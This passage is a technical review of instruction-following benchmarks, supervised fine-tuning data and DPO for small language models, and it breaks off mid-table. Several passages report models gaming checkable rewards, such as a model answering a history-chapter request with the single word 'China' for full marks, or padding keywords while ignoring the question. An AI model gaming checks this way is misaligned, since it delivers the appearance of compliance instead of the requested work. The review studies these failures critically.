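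Prompting alone can move a score that far. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), Qwen3-4B scored 65.4% with a plain prompt, 75.3% when the prompt told it to reason first, and 78.8% with a prompt tuned by an automatic search. According to *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), a test suite from the developers of OLMo applies the checks to the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. A model that uses a comma there would fail an instruction to avoid commas, even if its answer had none.

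IFEval scores also have sampling error. By the formula given earlier for win rates, a prompt-level score of 56.7% on 541 prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.567\times0.433/540}\approx0.021$, or 2.1 points, and a 95% range from about 52% to 61%. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small models from Liquid AI, reports that the 1.2-billion-parameter model beats the larger Qwen3-1.7B on IFEval by 74.89 to 73.98, but this difference is less than half a standard error.

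### What a passing answer can get wrong

A response can pass the program's check and still be wrong or incomplete. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, where and when, and sets a limit of 487 words. The sample answer is John Gamgee, London, 1876. The program checks only the word limit, so an answer with the wrong man, city and year would also pass, as would one that left out the year.

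The test also leaves out most of what people ask for. Zhou and colleagues excluded requests such as "write with a funny tone" because there is no clear standard for meeting them. They kept constraints they considered either easy to verify or common in practice. Many seem to have been kept because they are easy to verify, such as avoiding commas, which few people need in an essay.

Some developers have fixed the worst flaws in these checks. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives zero to any answer that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, however many constraints it satisfies. This rule does not penalise fluent answers that contain false facts.

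IFEval's prompts are also tidier than real messages. When *Individual and Combined Effects* added heavy typing errors to them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score fell from 56.7% to 43.4%. Imitating the English of second-language speakers lowered it less, to 50.2%. Typing errors may garble the required keywords, so the larger drop could partly result from a flaw in the test.

### Scores on unfamiliar constraints

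IFEval has only 25 types of constraint, so developers can easily write training examples for all of them, and many do. Kelly and colleagues trained their model on up to 270,000 examples from the IFEval-like dataset, and Tülu 3's developers built RLVR problems around IFEval's constraints. High scores are now common. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026), 66 models, many of them large, scored between 56.7% and 95.1% on IFEval, the narrowest range of the four tests in the study.

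*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether such models can follow constraints in general. The benchmark has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint that a program can check. Some constraints came from users of language models, and the researchers wrote others to test skills such as counting and copying. One requires two statements for every question, another requires every sentence to begin with the last word of the previous one, and a third requires a French word at regular intervals. The underlying requests are real messages from chatbot users, which the chatbot's operators had not released publicly.

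Small models do far worse on it. The LFM2 report tests 14 models, from 0.35 to 8.3 billion parameters, with the same software. Their IFEval scores run from 52 to 86 and their IFBench scores only from 16 to 30. These are seven of them:

| Model | Parameters | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-350M | 0.35 billion | 65.1 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 64.2 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | 52.4 | 16.9 |
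| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 74.0 | 21.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3.1 billion | 72.4 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 85.6 | 30.3 |
| Granite-4.0-H | 7 billion (1 billion active) | 81.1 | 18.4 |

LFM2-350M scores nearly 13 points higher than Llama-3.2-1B on IFEval but about the same on IFBench. Granite-4.0-H has the second-highest IFEval score of the 14 models, but its IFBench score is close to those of models a tenth of its size. IFBench has 300 prompts, which gives a standard error of a little over 2 points at these scores, so most of the IFBench differences in the table are too small to rank the models.

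Pyatkin and colleagues conclude from gaps like these that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning that they have learned its particular constraints rather than the general skill. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because IFBench's constraints are also harder. The researchers deliberately chose challenging ones, such as writing sentences with ever more alliteration, which many people would find difficult.

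Their training experiments are better evidence. In one, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on IFEval's own types of constraint but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20. It scored consistently lower on IFEval than a model trained on the test's own range. In another, they started with 29 new types of constraint, called IFTrain, and added more and more of IFEval's. The full mixture gave the best IFEval score, but the additions made much less difference to IFBench scores.

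Overfitting can also exaggerate the advantage of one training method over another. Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO with reinforcement learning on the same prompts and constraints, starting from the same checkpoints. Reinforcement learning scored 9 to 10 points higher on IFEval but only 1 to 3 points higher on IFBench. A test can also be too easy to show an improvement. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose only from 87.7 to 88.8 between SFT and the end of training, while its IFBench score rose from 29.7 to 39.7.

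### Using the checker as the reward

A more varied set of constraints does help. Pyatkin and colleagues took Tülu 3 8B after DPO and trained it further on IFTrain and IFEval constraints, up to five or six in a prompt, with a reward for each one that the program confirmed. They also tried adding a reward model, which raised the reward of a compliant answer if it was good in general and cut it if not. These are the results beside Tülu 3's ordinary checkpoints:

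| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Final release | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| DPO, then constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| DPO, then constraint training with a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Constraint training raised the model's IFBench score by 19 points. None of IFBench's constraints were supposed to be in the training set, IFTrain, but some closely match constraints that are. Both sets include a constraint that requires a given keyword at a set position in a set sentence, and IFTrain has a constraint that requires one palindrome, while a similar one in IFBench requires ten. Still, the model's score on IFBench's word-level constraints, such as avoiding two words in a row with the same first letter, rose from 7.0 to 48.1, and a few near-duplicates are unlikely to explain all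 of that gain.

The same training cut the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 12 points. Pyatkin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prompt that asks what price would maximise a flower shop's profit and requires certain keywords, highlighted text and at least 972 words. The model repeats the keywords in bold and never mentions flowers. When GPT-4.1 rated answers against the prompts with their constraints removed, it scored the model lower after constraint training than before. Adding the reward model restored most of the AlpacaEval 2 score but left an IFBench gain of under 5 points, though this run may also have been shorter.

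The reward in *VerIF* (2025) combines a program that checks length, keywords and format with a judge model that checks constraints on content and style. Removing the judge lowered the trained model's IFEval score from 84.5 to 74.7, even though IFEval needs no judge. The model also improved on several IFEval constraint types that were missing from its training data, so learning to follow constraints isn't just memorising a list.

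### Constraints on part of an answer

IFEval and IFBench apply each constraint to the whole reply, but people often want something in one part only, such as a table in the second section. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, introduced LIFT-Bench, a set of 784 tasks that each ask for a document on a given topic. Most supply an outline and attach constraints to individual sections. In a document about the ice hockey world championships, for example, the history section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and explain how the event began. (The English keyword in a German text is a reminder that the software that generates the tasks doesn't check constraints against one another.)

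A program checks the language and the word count. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, reads only the relevant section and decides whether it covers the required content. In tasks with an outline, following the outline counts for 10% of the score. Using a judge brings back some of the weaknesses of judge models. On 305 examples that people had also marked, the judge accepted 45 of the 78 sections they rejected. When given the whole document, it accepted 68 of them.

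None of the 17 models in the main comparison is known to have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The only small-model results come from an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and on their own training set, LIFT-Train. LIFT-Train rewards content as well as form. With IFTrain, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. When asked for a chapter of alternate history about China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the model replied "China" and received full marks. Answers stayed long with LIFT-Train, even in a version without outlines that was much more similar to IFTrain, so the content reward is probably the reason.

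The test scores after 180 steps are less flattering to LIFT-Train:

| Test | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

AdvancedIF and ComplexBench use instructions written by people and resemble neither training set. LIFT-Train raised the scores on both and IFTrain lowered them, a contrast Goldstein and colleagues emphasise, but each change is under 2 points and could be noise. LIFT-Train nearly doubled the score on its own benchmark and added about a point or less on the other four, so it seems to have kept the model from gaming the reward without making it much better at following other kinds of instruction.

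## Supervised instruction tuning and the choice of dialogue data

Supervised instruction tuning (SFT) turns a base model into one that can hold a conversation, which is the starting point for both constraint training and preference optimisation. The procedure is much the same everywhere, but the example dialogues differ widely. In one comparison, training the same 1.7-billion-parameter base model on different dialogues changed its IFEval score by about 21 points.

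### From a dialogue to a change in the weights

Training repeats four steps:

1. The software wraps each dialogue in the chat template and cuts the result into tokens.
2. The model reads the dialogue and, at every position, gives each possible next token a probability.
3. The loss records how little probability the model gave to the tokens in the example answer. The user's tokens serve as context and usually don't count.
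4. The software works out how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the shift.

Each round uses a batch of a few dozen to several thousand dialogues, and one pass through the whole dataset is called an epoch.

Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for a training program, gives the goal as minimising the negative log-likelihood of the answer, given the request. For $n$ examples, each with a request $x_i$ and an answer of $N_i$ tokens $y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,N_i}$, the average loss per token is

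$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\sum_i N_i}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,j}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,j-1}\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability it assigns. This is the cross-entropy loss of pre-training, applied only to the answers.

Suppose the example answer to a question about the capital of France has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and the marker that ends the turn. A base model might give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.01. Their losses are then 0.69, 0.22 and 4.61, with an average of 1.84. The perplexity is $e$ raised to that average, or 6.3, which is about what it would be if the model gave equal probability to six tokens at each step.

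The end marker accounts for more than four fifths of the loss in this example because the model already gives "Paris" a fairly high probability and the marker a very low one. The marker closes every answer in the dataset, while "Paris" appears in only a few, so every batch trains the model to stop after an answer. That is probably why Lambert's 1-billion-parameter model learned within a few hundred training steps to end its replies. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* compares the template to a grammar, which also has few rules and many examples of each. Layout habits, such as answering directly or using numbered lists, similarly recur across the examples.

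A model that skips supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can answer a question correctly and then fail to stop. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained the base version of Mistral 7B on preference pairs without SFT first. When they asked it a riddle about overtaking the second person in a race, it gave the right answer and then printed rows of empty role markers.

The loss treats every token of an example answer as correct, so the model also learns the mistakes in its training data. During training, the model predicts each token from the example's earlier tokens, not its own, so it never practises recovering from a bad start of its own. Both are reasons for developers to choose the dialogues carefully.

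### From human answers to generated dialogues

People wrote the early sets. One is No Robots, the source of Lambert's 10,000 examples. Another is Dolly, for which more than 5,000 contributors at the software company Databricks wrote 15,000 requests and answers on tasks from brainstorming to summarising. Sets like these are slow and expensive to extend.

Researchers at Stanford avoided the expense of human-written answers in 2023 with Alpaca, a set of 52,002 examples with answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. A language model can produce thousands of such examples, but some will be bad. Alpaca contained empty answers, instructions that had been merged together, and requests that led the model to make things up. A cleaned version, checked by hand, has 51,760 examples.

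UltraChat is much larger, with 1.47 million multi-turn dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo on 30 topics and 20 kinds of text. Tunstall and colleagues first trained on the whole set. The model tended to get capital letters wrong and to open with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. They used simple rules to correct the capitals in about 5% of the data and filtered out the unwanted replies, which left about 200,000 examples. They give no test scores for the model trained on the full set, so their report doesn't show whether the filtering made answers more helpful in other respects.

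Choosing answers for quality doesn't always help either. After one epoch of SFT on the filtered UltraChat, Tunstall and colleagues trained the model for another epoch on the answers that GPT-4 had rated highest in UltraFeedback. Its MT-Bench score fell from 6.64 to 6.19 and its AlpacaEval 1.0 win rate from 85.7% to 78.5%. The 7-point drop in win rate is well outside the margin of error, although they describe the extra epoch as making no difference.

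A later method, Magpie, uses the chat template to generate requests without a starting list. It gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continues the text with a request that a user might plausibly type. A second prompt gets the answer. The first Magpie sets used Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. For *SmolLM2*, Hugging Face's researchers used the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 instead, with system prompts to steer the topics, and generated a million three-turn conversations for a set named MagPie-Ultra. Smaller models then filtered the conversations for quality and safety and removed near-duplicates.

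They combined it with other data to make SmolTalk, which has 1.1 million examples:

| Part of SmolTalk | Examples |
|---|---|
| MagPie-Ultra conversations | 431,000 |
| New sets for summarising, rewriting and following constraints | 193,400 |
| Mathematics, from two existing sets | 162,000 |
| A sample of OpenHermes2.5, an existing general set | 100,000 |
| Function calling (requests to outside software) | 87,500 |
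| Python code | 50,700 |
| Other, including system prompts and long documents | 74,000 |

Tülu 3's developers ended up with a mixture of similar size. According to *Fixing It in Post* (2025), which compares the two mixtures, they collected 23.3 million candidate prompts from more than 20 sources and arrived at 939,344 examples. The mixture includes human-written sets such as No Robots as well as generated ones. It also includes a set for precise instruction following, which Lambert and colleagues released separately too. By late 2024, two of the best-documented open recipes included data aimed at the kind of constraints that IFEval tests.

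### SmolLM2 as a worked case

SmolLM2's developers built SmolTalk because the existing sets had disappointed them. Their 1.7-billion-parameter base model did better than its rivals of similar size, but after SFT on public data it did worse than the rivals' chat versions. To find out which data helped, they trained the same base model for one epoch on each of several datasets. The table gives the main results, with GSM8K for arithmetic and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for knowledge:

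| Training data | IFEval | MT-Bench | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes | 30.01 | 1.02 | 42.91 | 20.32 |
| UltraChat | 27.26 | 4.66 | 30.40 | 15.79 |
| MagPie-Pro, single-turn | 30.45 | 4.31 | 14.56 | 12.19 |
| MagPie-Pro, multi-turn | 31.66 | 5.40 | 20.55 | 11.97 |
| MagPie-Ultra | 35.49 | 5.22 | 24.34 | 12.01 |
| MagPie-Ultra with the three new sets | 48.16 | 5.28 | 19.94 | 12.43 |
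| SmolTalk | 46.67 | 5.49 | 43.75 | 18.19 |
| SmolTalk, two epochs (final SFT model) | 57.09 | 6.11 | 47.54 | 19.06 |

No dataset gives the best score on every test. OpenHermes gives the best knowledge score in the table and by far the best arithmetic score in the first six rows, but its MT-Bench score is close to 1, the lowest possible. It seems unlikely that a model able to solve 43% of the arithmetic problems deserved the lowest mark on nearly every turn. A fault in the format of its replies or in the test run is more likely, though the developers offer no explanation.

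In the two MagPie-Pro rows, switching from single-turn to multi-turn conversations raised the MT-Bench score by more than 1 point out of 10, but the IFEval score by only 1.2 out of 100. Half of the marks in MT-Bench are for replies to follow-up questions, which puts a model trained only on single-turn conversations at a disadvantage.

Adding the sets for constraints, rewriting and summarising produced the largest gain on IFEval, 12.7 points, while MT-Bench rose by 0.06 and GSM8K fell by 4.4. The developers had modelled the constraint set on IFEval. They used Qwen2.5-72B to generate 550,000 instructions with answers, then removed those with conflicting constraints or wrong answers, which left 56,300. They then removed every pair that shared a ten-word sequence with IFEval, which left about 36,000. The loss of over a third of the pairs at this step suggests that the generated instructions closely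 resembled IFEval's. The check removes only shared wording, so an instruction to use at least twelve sentences can stay in the training data even though IFEval has one that requires at least twenty-five.

The constraint set is the most likely cause of the jump, but the developers added all three sets at once, so the table can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show how much of the gain would carry over to unfamiliar constraints like those in IFBench.

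They tested mathematics data in the same way, in a mix of 20% mathematics and 80% general data. MetaMathQA raised the GSM8K score from 19.94 to 47.08 but lowered IFEval by 3 points and MT-Bench by about a quarter of a point. NuminaMath-CoT raised GSM8K only to 25.32 but gave the better score on competition problems and raised MT-Bench to 5.99. SmolTalk includes both datasets. The full mixture kept nearly all of the IFEval gain and recovered the arithmetic and knowledge scores, which were low with MagPie-Ultra alone.

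A second epoch on the same data then added another 10.4 points on IFEval, almost as much as the three new sets had. DPO afterwards left the IFEval and MT-Bench scores nearly unchanged. The gain from the second epoch makes the rest of the table harder to interpret, because one epoch on a large dataset is also more training than one epoch on a small one. Some of the differences between datasets may come from the number of updates, and giving each dataset equal training would test their content more fairly.

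Training data that suits this model may be too hard for a smaller one. For their 135- and 360-million-parameter models, the developers removed the function-calling data and the difficult MagPie-Ultra examples.

### Whether a small, well-chosen set is enough

SmolTalk is large, which goes against the idea that a model needs only a few excellent answers. LIMA made that idea famous in 2023 with roughly 1,000 hand-picked examples. A related claim is that discarding most of a dataset improves the resulting model.

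Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the second claim on Alpaca in *AlpaGasus*. They had ChatGPT score every example from 0 to 5 for accuracy and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. They then used the same script to train LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on this subset and on the full set. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders and preferred the models trained on the subset on all four sets of test requests. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 requests. By majority vote, the model trained on the subset won 63, lost 33 and tied 64, so the result didn't depend only on GPT-4's judgments.

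Both the selection and the number of examples mattered. Models trained on 9,000 random examples did worse than those trained on the chosen 9,000. Among the chosen examples, 9,000 worked better than 6,000, and 6,000 better than 3,000, though about 6,000 were enough to match the full set. On MMLU, a test of knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.8 after training on the subset, compared with 40.9 after training on the full set.

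Alpaca was an unusually flawed dataset, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the models' answers met constraints that a program can check. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reported both that kind of test and the kind Chen and colleagues ran, on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It compared five ways of picking the best 10% of the data from two training sets. One was Alpaca's successor, with answers from GPT-4, and the other was WizardLM, in which a language model had rewritten simple requests into harder ones.

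Its own method rests on a neat idea, that a good training example should also be a good example to put in a prompt. For each candidate, the software finds 32 similar requests, sorts them into five groups and takes the most complex from each. It then measures how much easier the model finds the answers to those five when the candidate precedes them. The measure of difficulty for an answer $y$ to a request $x$ is a ratio of perplexities,

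$$\text{IFD}(y\mid x)=\frac{\text{PPL}(y\mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)},$$

so a value near 1 means that reading the request hardly helped the model predict the answer. Candidates that lower this ratio most get the highest scores, with extra weight for helping on less similar requests. A final rule skips any candidate too close to one already in the subset.

Models trained on this 10% usually got higher judge scores than models trained on the full data. GPT-4.1-mini judged their responses better in all four combinations of model and dataset, with wins exceeding losses by between 17% and 31% of the requests. Their MT-Bench scores were 0.4 to 0.6 points higher, and their MMLU scores 1.6 to 5.2 points higher. Their length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores were higher in two combinations and lower in one. In the fourth, the full-data scores for Mistral are identical to those for Llama, which looks like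 a copying error.

IFEval reversed the result:

| Model and dataset | All the data | Best 10% subset | Worst 10% subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 48.8 | 42.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WizardLM | about 53 | 52.1 | 49.1 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 41.7 | 38.4 | 32.8 |
| Mistral 7B, WizardLM | 50.9 | 48.5 | 47.8 |

The full data beat all five selection methods in all four rows. Some of the gaps are within the margin of error for a single comparison, but all twenty favor the full data, which is hard to attribute to chance. The paper concludes that following instructions depends more on broad coverage than on the quality of each example.

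That may be right, but the models also differed in how many updates they received. Every model trained for three epochs, so those with the full data had about ten times as many. SmolLM2 gained 10 points on IFEval from a second pass through the same data, which added no coverage. Training the subset's models for longer would show how much of the IFEval gap comes from coverage. The difference in updates could also explain part of the subset's advantage on MMLU, since a model with fewer updates has had less chance to lose what it learned in pre-training. The general tests include no random 10% subset for comparison, so they can't separate the effect of good selection from that of less training.

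Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, selected only 100 training examples of at most 256 tokens each, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a language model's internal activity into separate features. Qwen 3 8B scored 1.59 points higher when tuned on 100 Alpaca examples than when tuned on the full set. The score was the harmonic mean of a judge's win rate and the results on a group of academic tests. The full set still gave better results on the academic tests, so the advantage must have come from the judge's win rate.

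A hundred examples can therefore be enough to produce answers that a judge model rates highly. There is much less reason to discard training data when a small model needs to respect a word limit or include a required phrase, at least until a study compares models trained equally long on the full and reduced datasets.

### One thousand examples or twenty thousand

The most systematic evidence on data quantity comes from *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* by Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025). They carried out 1,070 training runs on 12 base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four each from developers focusing on English, Chinese and Japanese. They used ten English datasets: three general (Alpaca, LIMA and UltraChat), two for code, two for mathematics and three from FLAN, a collection of older language tasks recast as instructions. They trained each model on 1,000 random examples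 from each dataset for up to ten epochs, and repeated the training with 20,000 examples for three of the models.

The larger samples gave no consistent advantage. Harada and colleagues conclude that 1,000 examples are often sufficient, and that 20,000 sometimes move a model away from its best state. Their 12 tests cover mathematics, code, knowledge and exams, and include MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 to measure instruction following. They don't include IFEval, so this result doesn't contradict the advantage of full datasets on checkable constraints.

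Averaged over the models, Alpaca and UltraChat improved scores on most tests, LIMA helped less, and FLAN lowered most scores. FLAN's knowledge examples average only 22 words, so training on them may teach a model to give answers that a judge considers too short, though that wouldn't explain losses on multiple-choice tests. UltraChat came last on IFEval in the SmolLM2 comparison, but that comparison used different tests and competing datasets.

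The best dataset also varied by model. Two datasets that complemented each other in one model could conflict in another, while models from the same family responded similarly. A developer therefore can't assume that the best dataset in someone else's comparison will be the best for their own model, especially if the comparison used a different base model.

Measuring a dataset's perplexity takes less compute than training on it, and can guide the choice of data. Harada and colleagues found that the lower a dataset's perplexity for the base model, the more the model tended to gain from training on it. The data's similarity to the test mattered much less, with a correlation with improvement of only 0.11 that was not statistically significant. Length was a modest predictor of improvement. This may mean that SFT works best when the training text is close to what the model could already produce,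 so that little needs to change besides the manner of answering. Text from language models also tends to have lower perplexity than human writing, which might partly explain LIMA's problems. However, these are correlations, and perplexity depends partly on how each model divides text into tokens.

Developers short of memory often use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Harada and colleagues found that LoRA and full training produced very similar models, though full training was better for difficult mathematics and LoRA was slightly better for open-ended questions.

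### Batch size, learning rate and the order of the data

The same data can also give different results under different training settings. Pareja, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Secret Recipe*, studied these settings on four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, mainly IBM's Granite 7B. Their main dataset had about 308,000 examples of instruction following, 231,000 of knowledge and 286,000 of complex skills. They changed one setting at a time and tested the model repeatedly during training.

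Teaching these in sequence, from simple to hard, gave Granite 7B almost the same best scores as mixing everything together. Mixed training reached 6.77 on MT-Bench and 53% on MMLU, while phased training reached 6.76 and 52%. But mixed training needed only 4.4 million examples, counting repeats, compared with 8.1 million for phased training. Mixing is also simpler, since nobody has to decide when one phase should end.

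Batch size mattered more:

| Examples per batch | MMLU | MT-Bench | Examples processed by the best MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 51.6 | 6.41 | 1.8 million |
| 3,840 | 52.6 | 6.77 | 4.4 million |
| 7,680 | 52.9 | 6.83 | 8.6 million |

A larger batch averages out the quirks of individual examples, so each update is less erratic. Raising the batch size from 128 to 3,840 added 0.36 points on MT-Bench but took about two and a half times the processing, and doubling it again added only 0.06. The smallest batch may be best for someone with one graphics card, because it improves the model fastest at first.

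Granite did best at $2\times10^{-5}$, the lowest learning rate in the main comparison. Raising the rate in stages to $10^{-4}$ lowered MT-Bench from 6.76 to 6.47 and GSM8K from 38% to 30%, while MMLU stayed at 52%. Mistral 7B did best at $10^{-6}$, a twentieth of Granite's rate. Two common refinements, raising the rate from a very low value at the start and reducing it towards the end, made little difference to the final scores, but reducing it let the model reach its best score with less than half as many examples.

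Pareja and colleagues also noticed that the runs with the highest training loss often produced the best models, even though SFT aims to lower that loss. The loss measures how exactly the model reproduces the example answers, and a model can get very good at that without becoming better at requests it hasn't seen. They suggest using the loss and the size of the early updates to abandon poor runs before they finish.

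They ran each setting with only one random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the examples. They also took the best score that each run reached on each test, which inflates every run's results and favors runs with more chances to reach a high score by luck. The effect of batch size is probably real because it appeared in both mixed and phased training, but a difference of 0.01 or 0.06 on MT-Bench could easily be noise.

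Their advice to keep the learning rate low may not apply to smaller models. SmolLM2's developers used $3\times10^{-4}$ for their 1.7-billion-parameter model, three times the highest rate that Pareja and colleagues tried, and still got the large gains on IFEval.

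## How preference optimisation works and why it follows instruction tuning

SFT trains a model on examples of what to write. Preference optimisation adds examples of what to avoid, by training on pairs of a better answer (chosen) and a worse one (rejected). Developers of small open models mostly use DPO for this, which is simple and takes little compute. DPO trains the model only on the difference between the two answers, so it works badly on a model that hasn't yet learned to hold a conversation.

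### Where the pairs come from

Many small teams have used UltraFeedback, the set behind OLMoE's DPO stage and several of the experiments described earlier. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, built it in three steps:

1. They collected 63,967 requests from six existing datasets, including 10,000 from UltraChat and 20,000 from conversations that people had shared online.
2. For each request, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4, and had each write an answer.
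3. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with written reasons.

The pool contained several sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Cui and colleagues wanted similar writing styles to appear in both good and bad answers, so that a model trained on the data couldn't simply learn to prefer one style.

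Tunstall and colleagues turned the scores into pairs for their Zephyr model by taking the answer with the highest average score as the chosen one and picking the rejected one at random from the other three. They didn't always reject the worst answer because they wanted variety and a harder training task.

GPT-4's scores help predict which answers people prefer. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model only on these scores and tested it on four sets of human judgements. Its choices matched people's preferences 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

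### From a reward to the DPO loss

For InstructGPT, OpenAI combined its reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes high-scoring answers more likely. PPO requires several networks and new answers generated throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to optimise for the same goal by training on fixed preference pairs with a single loss.

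Their derivation starts with a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good answer $y$ is as a reply to request $x$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as in the length correction for AlpacaEval. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%.

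Training should raise the average reward without moving the model too far from where it started. Let $\pi$ be the model's probability for an answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT checkpoint. The goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The average runs over the model's own answers. The second term penalises drift from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could settle on a few odd answers that happen to score well.

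The best possible model for this goal has a simple form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta=0.1$, an extra 0.1 of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

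Computing $Z(x)$ is hopeless in practice, since it covers every text the model could write. But taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends on the request and not on the answer. Both answers in a pair reply to the same request, so the term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss for one pair:

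$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_{\text{chosen}}-\Delta_{\text{rejected}})\big),$$

where, for either answer,

$$\Delta=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\Delta$ is the change in an answer's log-probability (the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities) since training began. The software therefore needs only the two answers and two copies of the model, one frozen. It runs both copies on both answers, computes the loss and adjusts the unfrozen copy. Tunstall and colleagues' training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 data-centre graphics cards.

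### One pair with numbers

Take $\beta=0.1$, the value used for Zephyr. At the start, the model and its reference are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$. The table shows three ways it could then move:

| | Change in chosen answer | Change in rejected answer | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +2 | −3 | 5 | 0.474 |
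| Both fall | −4 | −9 | 5 | 0.474 |
| Chosen falls, rejected rises | −1 | +4 | −5 | 0.974 |

In the second row the gap is $2-(-3)=5$, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.1\times5)=0.474$. The chosen answer has become about 7 times as likely as it was, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely.

The third row has the same loss, although the chosen answer is now about 55 times less likely than before. The rejected answer's probability has fallen even further, and the loss measures only the gap. If both answers become less likely, others must become more likely, and the formula does not determine which ones.

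This happens in real training, and *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls it likelihood displacement. In that paper's experiments, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". In a larger test, training Llama 3 8B to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to others lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs most responsible for the displacement largely prevented the drop. Pairs of answers that mean nearly the same thing are risky because lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other.

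The size of each update depends on how well the model already separates the pair. Each update is weighted by $\sigma(-\beta\times\text{gap})$, which is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 when the gap is 5 and 0.62 when the gap is −5, so pairs in the wrong order get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its reference. With $\beta=0.5$, a gap of 5 brings the loss down to 0.079, so widening the gap further can reduce the loss only slightly.

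### Why DPO alone failed

Tunstall and colleagues tested whether SFT was necessary by training the base version of Mistral 7B in four ways, with one epoch for each stage. The figures after the plus-minus signs are standard errors:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 1.0 |
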